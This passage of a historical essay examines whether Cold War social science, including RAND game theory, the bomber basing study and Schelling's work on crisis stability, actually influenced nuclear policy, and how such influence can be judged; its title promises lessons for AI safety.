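# What Cold War social science on preventing nuclear war achieved, and what AI safety can expect from social science

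## What research was funded to prevent nuclear war, and how can its influence be judged?

During the Cold War, American government agencies and private foundations paid economists, political scientists, psychologists and other scholars to study how a nuclear war might start and how to prevent one. Their work ranged from the mathematics of bargaining to surveys of what ordinary people feared. The researchers moved between universities, research institutes and government posts, and some of their writing was secret. Historians disagree about how much difference the research made.

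### The weapons and the ideas

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which showed it was close to having rockets that could carry a warhead to North America. In October 1962 the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear weapons and missile defences in 1972. Relations reached another low in 1983, when President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American launch, and a NATO exercise alarmed some officials in Moscow. In 1991 the two governments signed a treaty to cut their long-range forces, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of that year.

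Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the military's chief purpose had until then been to win wars, and "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes this line in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, an essay from the end of the Cold War. Besides weapons, deterrence requires that the enemy believe in the retaliation and decide that the risks of attacking outweigh the gains, according to a 1964 article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

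A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's forces before it can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after such an attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, made the distinction famous while working at RAND, a research corporation first funded by the US Air Force, where analysts developed much of nuclear strategy. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He estimated that even if the bombers were heavily sheltered and spread over ten sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it. He listed six things a retaliatory force had to do: run safely and affordably in peacetime,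 survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Vulnerable forces create a second problem. If striking first gives a large advantage and both sides think war is near, even a government that wants peace has a reason to attack, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war is near. Strategic stability is a broader, disputed term for a nuclear balance in which neither side is tempted to strike first or, in many uses, to race for more arms.

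Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, short of disarmament. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the standard case for it in 1961, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, limiting the costs and risks of the arms competition, and reducing the violence if war comes anyway. This argument was less obvious then than it sounds now. Jervis recalls that in the late 1950s an American who spoke of common interests with Moscow came close to looking "soft on Communism", and that most people treated disarmament and military policy as separate subjects or as opposites.

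### Who paid, and who did the work

The first funding came from the military. RAND began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces, and it hired mathematicians, economists and political scientists as well as engineers and physicists. Schelling's career was typical of how researchers moved between institutions. By 1960 he had been a government economist and a senior staff member at RAND, and he held a chair at Harvard. Secret government funds also went to universities, especially Princeton and Yale. Yale's president objected in 1951 to research this close to policy, and the centre doing it moved to Princeton with help from the Rockefeller Foundation.

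In the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961), the U.S. Congress created the civilian Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and "authorized and directed" its director to secure research, by contract or grant where useful. Most of the topics listed in the Act concern weapons, inspection and treaties, but three are plainly work for social scientists: reducing the danger of war from accident, miscalculation or surprise attack, including through better communication between governments; the economic and political consequences of disarmament, such as the fate of arms industries; and, in a broad clause, the social, psychological and other factors in preventing war. ACDA's own account of the results of the research it funded is sobering.

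Foundations became the leading funders in the 1970s. The Ford Foundation paid for university centres from 1973, partly because it worried that the first generation of arms control experts would retire without successors. The MacArthur Foundation began funding on a larger scale in 1984, and also encouraged security research in fields that had seldom studied the subject, including anthropology and sociology.

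In the 1980s, new programmes focused on human behaviour. *Preventing nuclear conflict* (Kahan, 1983), a RAND note sponsored by the Carnegie Corporation and Ford, examined what the behavioural sciences could contribute. Carnegie then funded a project on avoiding nuclear war, run jointly by RAND and a centre RAND shared with the University of California, Los Angeles. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989), written for that project, modelled how leaders might reason about striking first, whereas earlier analysts had mostly compared forces. In the mid-1980s the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee on behavioural and social science and the prevention of nuclear war (the NRC committee). Its first volume, *Behavior, society, and nuclear war* (edited by Tetlock and others,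 1989), reviewed decision-making in crises, security negotiations, public opinion and the causes of war among great powers. Foundations moved most of their money elsewhere soon after the Cold War ended.

### Preventing a war, fighting one, surviving one

Much Cold War social science had nothing to do with preventing nuclear war. The period's best-known scandal, the US Army's Project Camelot of 1964 and 1965, concerned the causes of revolution in poorer countries and how governments might prevent it. This was counterinsurgency research, so its record is not direct evidence about whether anyone made nuclear war less likely.

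Research on nuclear war itself is harder to classify. The Office of Civil Defense, part of the Defense Department, hired the firm Human Sciences Research to project what American society would be like after a massive nuclear attack. The firm drew on psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, economists, historians, mathematicians and political scientists, nearly the same mix of disciplines that studied prevention, but it studied what would happen if prevention failed.

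In other cases, one study served both purposes. In 1959 Wohlstetter and his colleague Henry Rowen argued, in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, that the country needed "both to deter a general war and to fight it if deterrence fails." They thought the ability to fight could make a real difference to the size of the disaster. But in a 1960 passage that appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter conceded that a force able to blunt a badly planned enemy attack might suggest an intention to strike first, unless it was accompanied by a very strong second-strike capability.

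Research that helps prevent nuclear war is hard to separate from research that doesn't. For example, a study of fallout shelters could help prevent war, because a government that can protect its population makes more believable threats. But it could also make war more likely, because shelters may look to the enemy like preparation for a first strike. A workable rule is to count research as preventive if its sponsors or authors meant it to make nuclear war less likely, though this doesn't guarantee that the research had that effect.

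### How research reaches a decision

Since the 1970s, scholars have found that research usually does not influence policy in the way people imagine, where an official has a problem, a study solves it, and a decision follows. The central figure in this work is Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who spent years studying how officials used social research. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) describes the kinds of use she identified and later additions to them. Four kinds of influence matter for the nuclear case.

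Direct use, which Weiss called "instrumental", occurs when a finding or proposal changes a particular decision, and it is uncommon. According to Weiss's 1979 article, as summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, it requires a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Someone must also have identified the information needed. The research must fit the circumstances of the choice and produce clear, strong findings while the officials are still deciding. The officials must understand the findings, which must not offend strong political interests. Weiss thought that single studies did sometimes affect decisions directly, but usually narrow, low-level ones. If she was right, research is more likely to have directly changed a decision about a safety device than one about national strategy.

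Conceptual use occurs when research changes how officials think about a problem without settling one decision. Weiss believed this was probably the most common kind of use, and Davies and Nutley (2015) were still arguing against the fixation on single decisions in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*. For example, a defence official might stop asking how many bombers each side has and start asking how many would survive an attack. The budget might not change that day, but the official may judge every later proposal differently. Oversimplified and mistaken ideas spread the same way as good ones, and Weiss warned that the result could be "endarkenment".

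Research can also be used to justify what policymakers already want. An air force that wants more bombers, for example, may cite a study of their vulnerability to get them. *Research Utilization in Policymaking* (Greenberg and Mandell, 1990), a study of how large welfare experiments affected American legislation, distinguishes two uses of this kind. Sometimes a citation is added to a settled position and doesn't affect the outcome. At other times, citing research strengthens one side's argument enough to win a dispute it would otherwise have lost, so the research changes the outcome without changing anyone's initial opinion.

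Finally, research can influence policy through the people who take part in it. *The utilisation of health research in policy-making* (Hanney, Gonzalez-Block and colleagues, 2003) counts trained researchers among the direct products of research, alongside publications. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* describes how taking part in research can change how people think and behave, whatever the findings. A programme could therefore matter even if nobody read its reports, provided its graduates later ran a ministry. Ashton Carter, who worked at Harvard's Ford-funded centre, became US secretary of defense.

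These kinds of use overlap, and the National Research Council doubts that officials can say precisely how they used what they knew. A former official's memoir that credits a famous book is rather weak evidence of the book's influence.

### Four tests of influence

A claim that some piece of research helped to prevent nuclear war contains several smaller claims, and each can fail separately.

1. The research came before the decision.
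2. Records link the two.
3. The decision would probably have differed without the research.
4. The decision lowered the risk of war.

Checking dates rules out many claims that research influenced policy. Greenberg and Mandell describe four American experiments, begun between 1968 and the end of 1971, that tested a guaranteed minimum income. Congress considered a plan of that kind in 1970 and 1971, when the only results were highly preliminary ones from one of the four. Later experiments tested programmes to move welfare recipients into work, and Congress passed a law along those lines in 1988. But according to a Senate aide who helped draft the bill, most of its key provisions existed before the drafters took account of the findings, which altered only details.

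Judging a study's influence also depends on good records, such as a memorandum that cites it, minutes of a briefing, or a draft that changed after a briefing. These are hard to find in the nuclear field because so much of it was secret. Wohlstetter complained that secrecy led able people into error, and gave the example of the physicist Patrick Blackett, who in 1956 thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Secrecy can also mislead historians, because a missing document may mean that nobody used the research, or only that the file is still closed.

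It is also hard to know what would have happened without the social scientists, because military officers, engineers and physicists worked on many of the same dangers and may have arrived at the same ideas. Greenberg and Mandell consider it virtually impossible to establish what policy would have been without a body of research, so they ask the easier question of whether the decision would have differed if the findings had been the opposite. For instance, would the Air Force have left its bombers as they were if RAND's analysts had found them safe on their bases? Weiss's rule of thumb is that the more officials' ideology, interests and other information already point in one direction, the less any study is likely to move them.

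### Judging the prevention of a war that never came

A historian with good archives can often complete the first three tests, but the fourth is much harder. Hanney and colleagues, writing about medicine, separate the effect of research on policy from the effect of policy on health, and advise evaluators to establish the effect on policy before attempting the other. Measuring the effect on health is difficult but possible, because there are many patients and their outcomes vary. The Cold War happened only once and without a nuclear war, so evaluators have no such range of outcomes to compare.

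The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is only weak evidence that research made it less likely. Suppose the risk was the same in each of the 42 years from 1949 to 1991, and that each year was independent of the others. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of getting through all 42 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *r*)^42. That chance is about 43 per cent if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, and about 66 per cent if it is 1 per cent. A policy that halved the risk would have been among the most valuable in history. Yet someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should be only about 60 per cent confident in the lower one after 42 years without a nuclear war.

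The absence of nuclear war could also mean that the danger was always small. Wohlstetter wrote in 1958 that both critics and defenders of Western policy thought a general nuclear war extremely unlikely, a view he was writing to dispute. If they were right, there was little risk for research to reduce.

Since the outcome cannot settle the matter, a judgement has to rest on some theory of what causes wars, as Jervis points out, and the theories conflict. Deterrence theory holds that wars start when a state looks too weak or too irresolute to stop an aggressor, as Britain did before 1939. The spiral model holds that they start when each side's efforts to protect itself frighten the other, which is one reading of 1914. These theories can imply opposite policies on the same weapon. Under the spiral model, the United States should not want Soviet missiles to be easy to destroy, because a frightened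 Soviet leader might fire them early. Under deterrence theory, it may want them to be easy to destroy, because American threats to defend Europe are then more credible. So two historians can agree on every document, agree that a study caused a decision, and still disagree about whether the study did good.

Lorell and Gantz (1985) surveyed the field in *Avoiding Nuclear War*, four decades after Hiroshima, and found that analysts still disagreed about how a war might start, how nuclear weapons had changed the role of war, and what managing escalation was supposed to achieve. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) reports that scholars still disagree about the causes of war, and raises the question, "How would we know good arms control if we saw it?"

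Jervis himself thought that the major advances in arms control at the end of the Cold War owed less to intellectual ingenuity than to changes inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. Those changes are a serious rival explanation for any success after 1985, even if every arms control theorist was right.

The fourth test is easier to apply to a particular route to war than to the Cold War as a whole. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. Jervis writes that this convinced President Kennedy the situation was too dangerous to continue. The incident is evidence that subordinates could push two cautious governments towards a war neither wanted. We can then examine whether a lock on weapons, a communication link or a change in procedure closed off a route of that kind, and whether it opened another. We can't check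 a broad doctrine of deterrence in this way, so claims for its success deserve less confidence.

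## Did game theory guide nuclear policy?

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern founded the field with a 1944 book. RAND took it up because of its possible applications to global nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. There is little evidence that game theory's theorems guided any major nuclear decision. The case that its looser ideas did so is stronger, though harder to check.

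### Zero-sum games and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose an attacker can send a bomber to one of two targets, worth 3 and 1, and the defender can fully protect only one of them. If the attacker always went for the larger target, the defender would always guard it, so the attacker does best by choosing at random, with a one in four chance of attacking the larger target. The defender does best by guarding the larger target with a three in four chance. By playing this way, either side can keep the average damage at 3/4, whatever the other does. This average is called the value of the game, and von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices has one.

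Problems like this came up in air defence. The mathematician Robert Aumann told his colleague Hart (2005), in *An Interview with Robert Aumann*, that he entered game theory in the 1950s through a study for Bell Labs, which was developing a defensive missile. He worked on how to defend a city against a squadron in which a few aircraft carried nuclear weapons and the rest were decoys. The political scientist Zagare (2018) writes in *Explaining the Long Peace* that military analysts applied game theory to tactics almost at once and met few objections. This fits Weiss's view that research most easily changes narrow, low-level decisions.

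Going to war is a different kind of problem, because both sides can lose. In the game now called the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose without knowing each other's choice. Zagare applies it to two nuclear powers that can each wait or attack. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
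| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by attacking whether B waits (4 rather than 3) or attacks (2 rather than 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore attack and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

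### The 1950 experiment at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at RAND, wanted to know whether real people would play the equilibrium. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth 1993) describes the test they ran in January 1950. Their version favoured one player. The payoffs were in cents, with the row player's first.

| | Column defects | Column cooperates |
|---|---|---|
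| **Row cooperates** | −1, 2 | ½, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 0, ½ | 1, −1 |

The economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams played 100 rounds, communicating only through their choices. If both had defected every time, as the equilibrium requires, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents. If both had cooperated every time, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar.

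In fact, Alchian earned 40 cents and Williams 65 cents. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both men cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14, while Alchian defected alone in 18 and Williams alone in 8. Alchian disliked that cooperation paid Williams more, so he kept defecting, and Williams would punish him on the next move. Williams called him "a shady character" in his log. Both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian then defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

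Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally play Nash equilibria and tend instead to split the difference. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) proposed adding such a principle to the theory. Nash disagreed, pointing out that 100 rounds between the same two people make up one long game, in which each can respond to what the other has done. For example, a player might cooperate until the other defects, and then defect in every remaining round.

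This plan is not quite an equilibrium if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players should defect then. Since they will defect in round 100 anyway, a defection in round 99 can't be punished either, and the same reasoning runs back to round 1. But if nobody knows when the game will end, the plan can be an equilibrium. With Flood and Dresher's payoffs, it is one if the chance of another round is always at least two-thirds. Nash thought 100 rounds was too many for anyone to reason all the way back, so he expected cooperation with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end", which is roughly what happened. He was surprised by how much money the two men had wasted. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation.

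One pair of colleagues playing for pennies provides almost no evidence about governments. The result also varied between laboratory experiments. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, discussed other experiments with much less cooperation and attributed the discrepancy to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

Nash's objection matters more for nuclear policy than the experiment does. Two self-interested rivals can keep an arms agreement if each expects the other to abandon it after a violation. The threat of punishment may not prevent a first strike, because if the strike succeeds, the victim may have no next round in which to punish it.

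### A theory bought for the Geneva talks

The clearest case of game theory bought for arms control began in 1964, when ACDA started working with Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm that Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn had founded. The first project treated inspection as a game between an inspector and someone who may have something to hide. A larger project on the Geneva disarmament negotiations with the Soviet Union followed in 1965. Its members included Michael Maschler, Richard Stearns and four people who later won the Nobel prize in economics: Aumann, Gerard Debreu, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

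Aumann and Maschler worked under a contract on gradual disarmament. They noticed that the same governments kept meeting, and that neither knew what weapons the other held. An American proposal might therefore reveal something about American forces that the Soviets could use in later rounds. According to the summary of *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, Maschler and Stearns, 1995), neither side could tell what a given agreement would be worth to it, because it was unsure of the other's arsenal and capacity to produce weapons.

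The simplest version of their model has two zero-sum games. Chance picks game 1 with probability *p* and game 2 otherwise. The informed side learns which game was picked, while the uninformed side knows only *p*. The two sides play that game repeatedly and see each other's moves after every round, so the uninformed side can try to infer the game from its opponent's moves. Both care about their long-run average payoff.

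If the informed side ignores its knowledge and plays the same way in both games, the opponent learns nothing, and the two sides are in effect playing an average of the two games, weighted by *p*. The informed side can always secure the value of this averaged game, *u*(*p*), per round, but it may be able to do better by revealing some information.

Suppose *p* is 1/2 and the informed side opens with one of two moves, top or bottom. It plays top three times in four in game 1, and one time in four in game 2. An opponent who sees top should then give game 1 a probability of 3/4, and one who sees bottom should give it 1/4. If the informed side reveals nothing further, its expected payoff is the average of *u*(3/4) and *u*(1/4). By adjusting these odds, it can spread the opponent's beliefs in any way that leaves their average at *p*. On a graph of *u*, it can therefore reach any point on a straight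 line between two points of the curve.

Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value equals the smallest concave function on or above *u*, written Cav *u*(*p*). A concave curve never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. In the long run, the informed side can't get more than Cav *u*(*p*), because every profitable use of its knowledge shifts the opponent's beliefs, and those beliefs can shift only by a limited amount before they settle. *Reviews and Comments*, by the mathematician Sorin, explains that the value of a game of *n* rounds is at most Cav *u*(*p*) + *C*/√*n*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the game. With a hundred times as many rounds, the limit on the extra gain per round falls to a tenth.

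Two small examples show how much the answer can vary. In the first, the informed side chooses the row and receives these payoffs:

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a country can hide material at a northern or a southern site. Only one site is usable, and only the country knows which. In each round, an inspector visits one site and then learns which site the country chose. The country gains 1 point if it uses the usable site while the inspector is at the other one.

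The averaged game has *p* in the top left corner, 1 − *p* in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. If the country plays top with probability 1 − *p*, it gets *p*(1 − *p*) whatever the inspector does, and the inspector can prevent it from getting more. So *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*). This function is concave, so the long-run value is *u*(*p*) itself and the country should reveal nothing. When *p* = 1/2, a country that always went to the good site would gain 1/2 on average in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the inspector would know where to look. If it instead ignored its knowledge and chose at random, it would gain 1/4 on average every round, and its total gain would be larger from the third round on.

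Suppose instead that the signs are reversed, so the informed side loses 1 wherever it gained 1 before. For example, a convoy can take either of two roads, only one of which is open to ambush, and the enemy can wait beside only one. The convoy's commander knows which road is exposed. The value of the averaged game is now −*p*(1 − *p*), which falls from zero at both ends to −1/4 in the middle. The smallest concave function above this curve is a flat line at zero. The commander gets zero by taking the safe road every time. The enemy soon learns which road is exposed but can't use this knowledge, so the commander should reveal it fully.

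Aumann summed up the idea for Hart: "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". For other payoffs, the best policy can be partial disclosure.

### What became of the reports

In the Geneva talks, unlike in this model, both governments had secrets and both could gain from an agreement. The team also studied these harder cases, with less complete results. Sorin notes that when both sides have private information, the infinitely repeated game may have no value. When both sides can gain, distrust and the chance of cheating can prevent cooperation that would benefit them both. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found some of the equilibria for games in which both sides can gain. These equilibria were not fully described until the 1980s, and then only for games in which just one side has a secret.

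It's also hard to see how a negotiator would have applied the theorem. Diplomats already knew that a proposal can reveal information. The theorem added exact conditions for when that is worth doing, but to calculate them, someone would have needed a payoff for every combination of moves and a probability for every possible Soviet arsenal.

Aumann mentions no negotiator who used the results when he describes the project to Hart, and Sorin mentions none in his review. The reports date from 1966 to 1968, early enough to have affected the 1972 agreements, but neither man connects the two. The reports were very hard to get. Hart recalls enthusiasts passing around bootlegged mimeographs, and Sorin got copies of three reports through a lucky meeting with a colleague. MIT Press didn't publish the main papers until 1995. ACDA may have used the results without leaving a public trace, but on this evidence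 the contract did nothing for arms control.

This work did a great deal for economics. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, points out that an investor who knows that a small company has a valuable new product faces the same problem as the country with the hidden site. If he buys too many shares, everyone will guess why and the price will jump, but if he buys too few, he'll hardly profit. Hart credits the Mathematica reports with the first research on repeated games of this kind, and places them among wider work on auctions, insurance markets and contracts. The database EconPapers lists 408 citations of the 1995 collection.

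In 2005 Aumann shared the Nobel prize in economics with Thomas Schelling. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes the ACDA work as the foundation of the theory of repeated games with incomplete information. But it most emphasizes Aumann's work on long-term cooperation, which he began publishing in 1959, before ACDA existed. So the agency deserves only part of the credit for the prize.

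### Can game theory explain deterrence?

The economist Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, argues that game theory can't explain why deterrence held, and that formal theory "offers little guidance" about conflict. Field holds that if each side cares only about itself and has some chance of destroying the other's forces or its will to retaliate, the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, so each should attack. Changing the military balance barely helps, because the stronger side should strike to disarm its enemy and the weaker side should strike before it loses its weapons.

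Von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. Field writes that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both seriously considered preventive war, but that neither would approve an unprovoked surprise attack. So the government rejected the advice of game theory's most famous founder on the largest question, whether to attack first. Field concludes that deterrence worked because people, unlike the players in game theory, are not purely self-regarding.

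Zagare disputes almost every step. He finds no good evidence that von Neumann thought of the Cold War as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and notes that the game gives no advantage to moving first, so it can't justify a first strike. His main objection is that the standard game leaves out retaliation. He and the mathematician Marc Kilgour studied a version in which both sides first choose whether to wait or attack, and a side that waited while the other attacked can then strike back. The rankings stay the same. A victim of attack compares losing (1) with war (2) and retaliates. Once both sides foresee this, their opening choice looks like this:

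| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Attacking now never leaves either side better off. The game has two equilibria in which the players would really carry out their threats. In one, both sides attack. In the other, which both prefer, they wait, ready to retaliate. So two rational, self-interested governments can deter each other.

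The weak point is the assumption that the victim can always strike back. Suppose a first strike has a chance *s* of disarming the enemy, and treat the rankings as payoffs. Attacking an enemy that waits is then worth 4*s* + 2(1 − *s*), which exceeds the 3 from peace when *s* is above one half. The exact threshold means little because the numbers are only rankings, but whether attacking is better than waiting clearly depends on how well the enemy's weapons would survive, which Wohlstetter was asking about in 1958. Zagare replies that peaceful equilibria also exist when each side is unsure whether the other would retaliate, but he grants that showing deterrence to be consistent with rational choice doesn't show it to be robust.

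The result also depends on what leaders want after an attack. Schelling and many other strategists used the game of Chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides and losing is second worst. A rational victim would therefore give in, which makes a threat to retaliate hard to believe. Schelling answered that seeming less than fully rational can help. Zagare objects that this assumes leaders are rational when others deter them but irrational when they deter others, and that a theory that allows both can explain anything.

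Zagare's argument is stronger on the logic. Game theory allows for peace between rational rivals, so Field is wrong to treat war as its only prediction. But Field's doubts about practical guidance still hold. A small change in the assumed preferences or the order of moves turns advice to wait into advice to attack, and an official can't learn from the mathematics which assumptions fit Soviet leaders. Zagare and Kilgour published their model in 2000, so it could not have guided anyone during the Cold War. The two scholars agree on much of the history. Field finds that leading analysts were losing faith in game theory by the end of the 1960s, and Zagare writes that its use in international relations almost disappeared after 1960 and revived only in the late 1970s. Formal game theory was therefore at a low point when the American and Soviet governments negotiated the agreements of 1972.

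### The looser influence

Aumann claims much more influence for informal game theory. He told Hart that the "game-theoretic school" of Henry Kissinger and the strategist Herman Kahn influenced Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis. By game theory he meant something looser than theorems, such as the argument that fallout shelters can look aggressive. His account is weak evidence, because he gave it more than forty years after the crisis, got the year of the crisis wrong and cited no document.

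Schelling is the strongest candidate for influence of this kind. The Swedish academy thinks his books "may well have contributed significantly" to deterrence and disarmament. It admits that military secrecy makes this hard to assess, and cites as a clue his 1993 award for research relevant to preventing nuclear war. The award shows that other scholars admired the work, but not that a president used it. Field finds it hard to identify Schelling's influence on the strategic debates of the 1950s, partly because his government service under Truman concerned foreign aid. In 1960 Schelling himself called the promise of game theory in international strategy "so far unfulfilled". He also argued that nobody could deduce the principles of successful strategy without evidence of how people behave. His account of how mutual fear could set off a surprise attack, which is part of the work on crisis stability,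 was more influential than his mathematics.

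## Did research on crisis stability shape forces and treaties?

Research on crisis stability influenced American policy more clearly than formal game theory did. A RAND study of bomber bases helped change how the Air Force protected its planes, and Schelling's account of mutual fear gave arms controllers a standard for judging weapons. It is less certain how much the 1972 treaties depended on that standard, or whether they made war less likely.

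### Where to keep the bombers

In the summer of 1951 a RAND team under Wohlstetter began a study of air bases to answer questions from Air Force headquarters. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined the bomber force planned for 1956 to 1961. The force was to consist mainly of about 1,600 B-47s, which could reach targets 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling. In peacetime most of them would sit on 30 bases in the United States, at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. If war began, they would move to a network of about 70 bases overseas.

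Bombers based near the Soviet Union were cheap to operate but easy to destroy. Bombers based in the United States were safer, but extending their range with tanker aircraft was expensive. A B-47 force with tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 nautical miles as one flying 1,750 miles without them, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. The team compared four arrangements by the cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers attacked the American bases.

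According to the calculations, 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers in the United States if they arrived without adequate warning. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the planes away, and losses would fall below 20 per cent. Bombers overseas were more vulnerable because five-sixths of the bases there were within 100 miles of the sea and would get very little warning. A small number of bombs could destroy most of the planes that had survived the attack at home.

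Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers at home and using overseas bases only for refuelling. A bomber would need only two or three hours on a base near enemy territory, so an attacker would usually find the runways empty. The extra facilities would add about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a group of bombers. A campaign that used tankers instead of refuelling bases would cost more than three times as much.

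The team also considered spreading the bombers over more bases, but the Soviets could respond by building more bombs. They could also overcome shelters with larger bombs. Extra air defences of the existing type would cost about as much as they saved. Getting the planes away before the bombs fell was the only protection that did not depend much on how strong the Soviets became.

### What the Air Force changed

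The Air Force took the study seriously. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952, and the team briefed officers throughout the headquarters. An Air Force committee wrote its own analysis in September 1953. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) records all this. The basing study passes the first two tests of influence better than most Cold War social science, because it came before the changes in the force and documents connect it to the officials responsible.

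It is harder to show that the Air Force would have acted differently without RAND. By the RAND team's own account, the official plan already had many elements of the team's preferred system and was moving closer to it. Some bomber groups had recently adopted overseas refuelling. Other studies, including one by the Air Defense Command in 1953, examined how vulnerable the bombers were. If RAND's analysts had declared the bombers safe, these studies and the growing Soviet stockpile would still have given the Air Force reasons to move them. RAND probably made the change faster and more thorough.

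The problem was also far from solved. In 1956 RAND still concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any large retaliation. It proposed some fifty measures, including better warning, faster reactions and alternative airfields, which would cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bombers and their defence. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the bomber defences of the 1950s would be useless against missiles that arrived with almost no warning.

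Wilson (2019) reports in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that by October 1957 General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, was placing up to a third of his bombers on fifteen-minute alert. The command also adopted the "fail-safe" procedure that Wohlstetter's team had recommended in 1956, under which bombers that took off on a warning would fly to a set point and go on to their targets only if they received a further order. This is the strongest case of the military directly using the basing work, and it concerned a narrow operational matter, as Weiss would have expected.

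It is unclear whether the changes lowered the risk of war. Bombers that could escape an attack were a less tempting target, but they also had to respond to false alarms. The 1954 report had suggested an automatic trigger sensitive enough to send the bombers from their bases two or three times a year. It recommended keeping these flights to safety separate from any plan of attack. Under fail-safe, however, bombers would fly towards their targets while the government checked the warning. When Power briefed the National Security Council in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such flights for a real attack and strike first.

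### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling was working on this danger in London at the time. He thought neither government was likely to choose a nuclear war, but either might start one for fear of being attacked. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) compared the two countries to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

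The following illustration is simpler than Schelling's own model. Let *q* be the chance that the other side strikes, and count peace as zero loss. Let *a* be the loss from striking an opponent that was not going to strike, *b* the loss from being struck while waiting, and *c* the loss if both strike. Waiting has an expected loss of *qb*, and striking has an expected loss of *qc* + (1 − *q*)*a*. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when *q* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b* − *c*).

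| | Secure forces | Vulnerable forces |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: strike an opponent that would have waited | 80 | 10 |
| *b*: wait and be struck | 100 | 100 |
| *c*: both strike | 95 | 60 |
| Striking pays if *q* is above | 0.94 | 0.2 |

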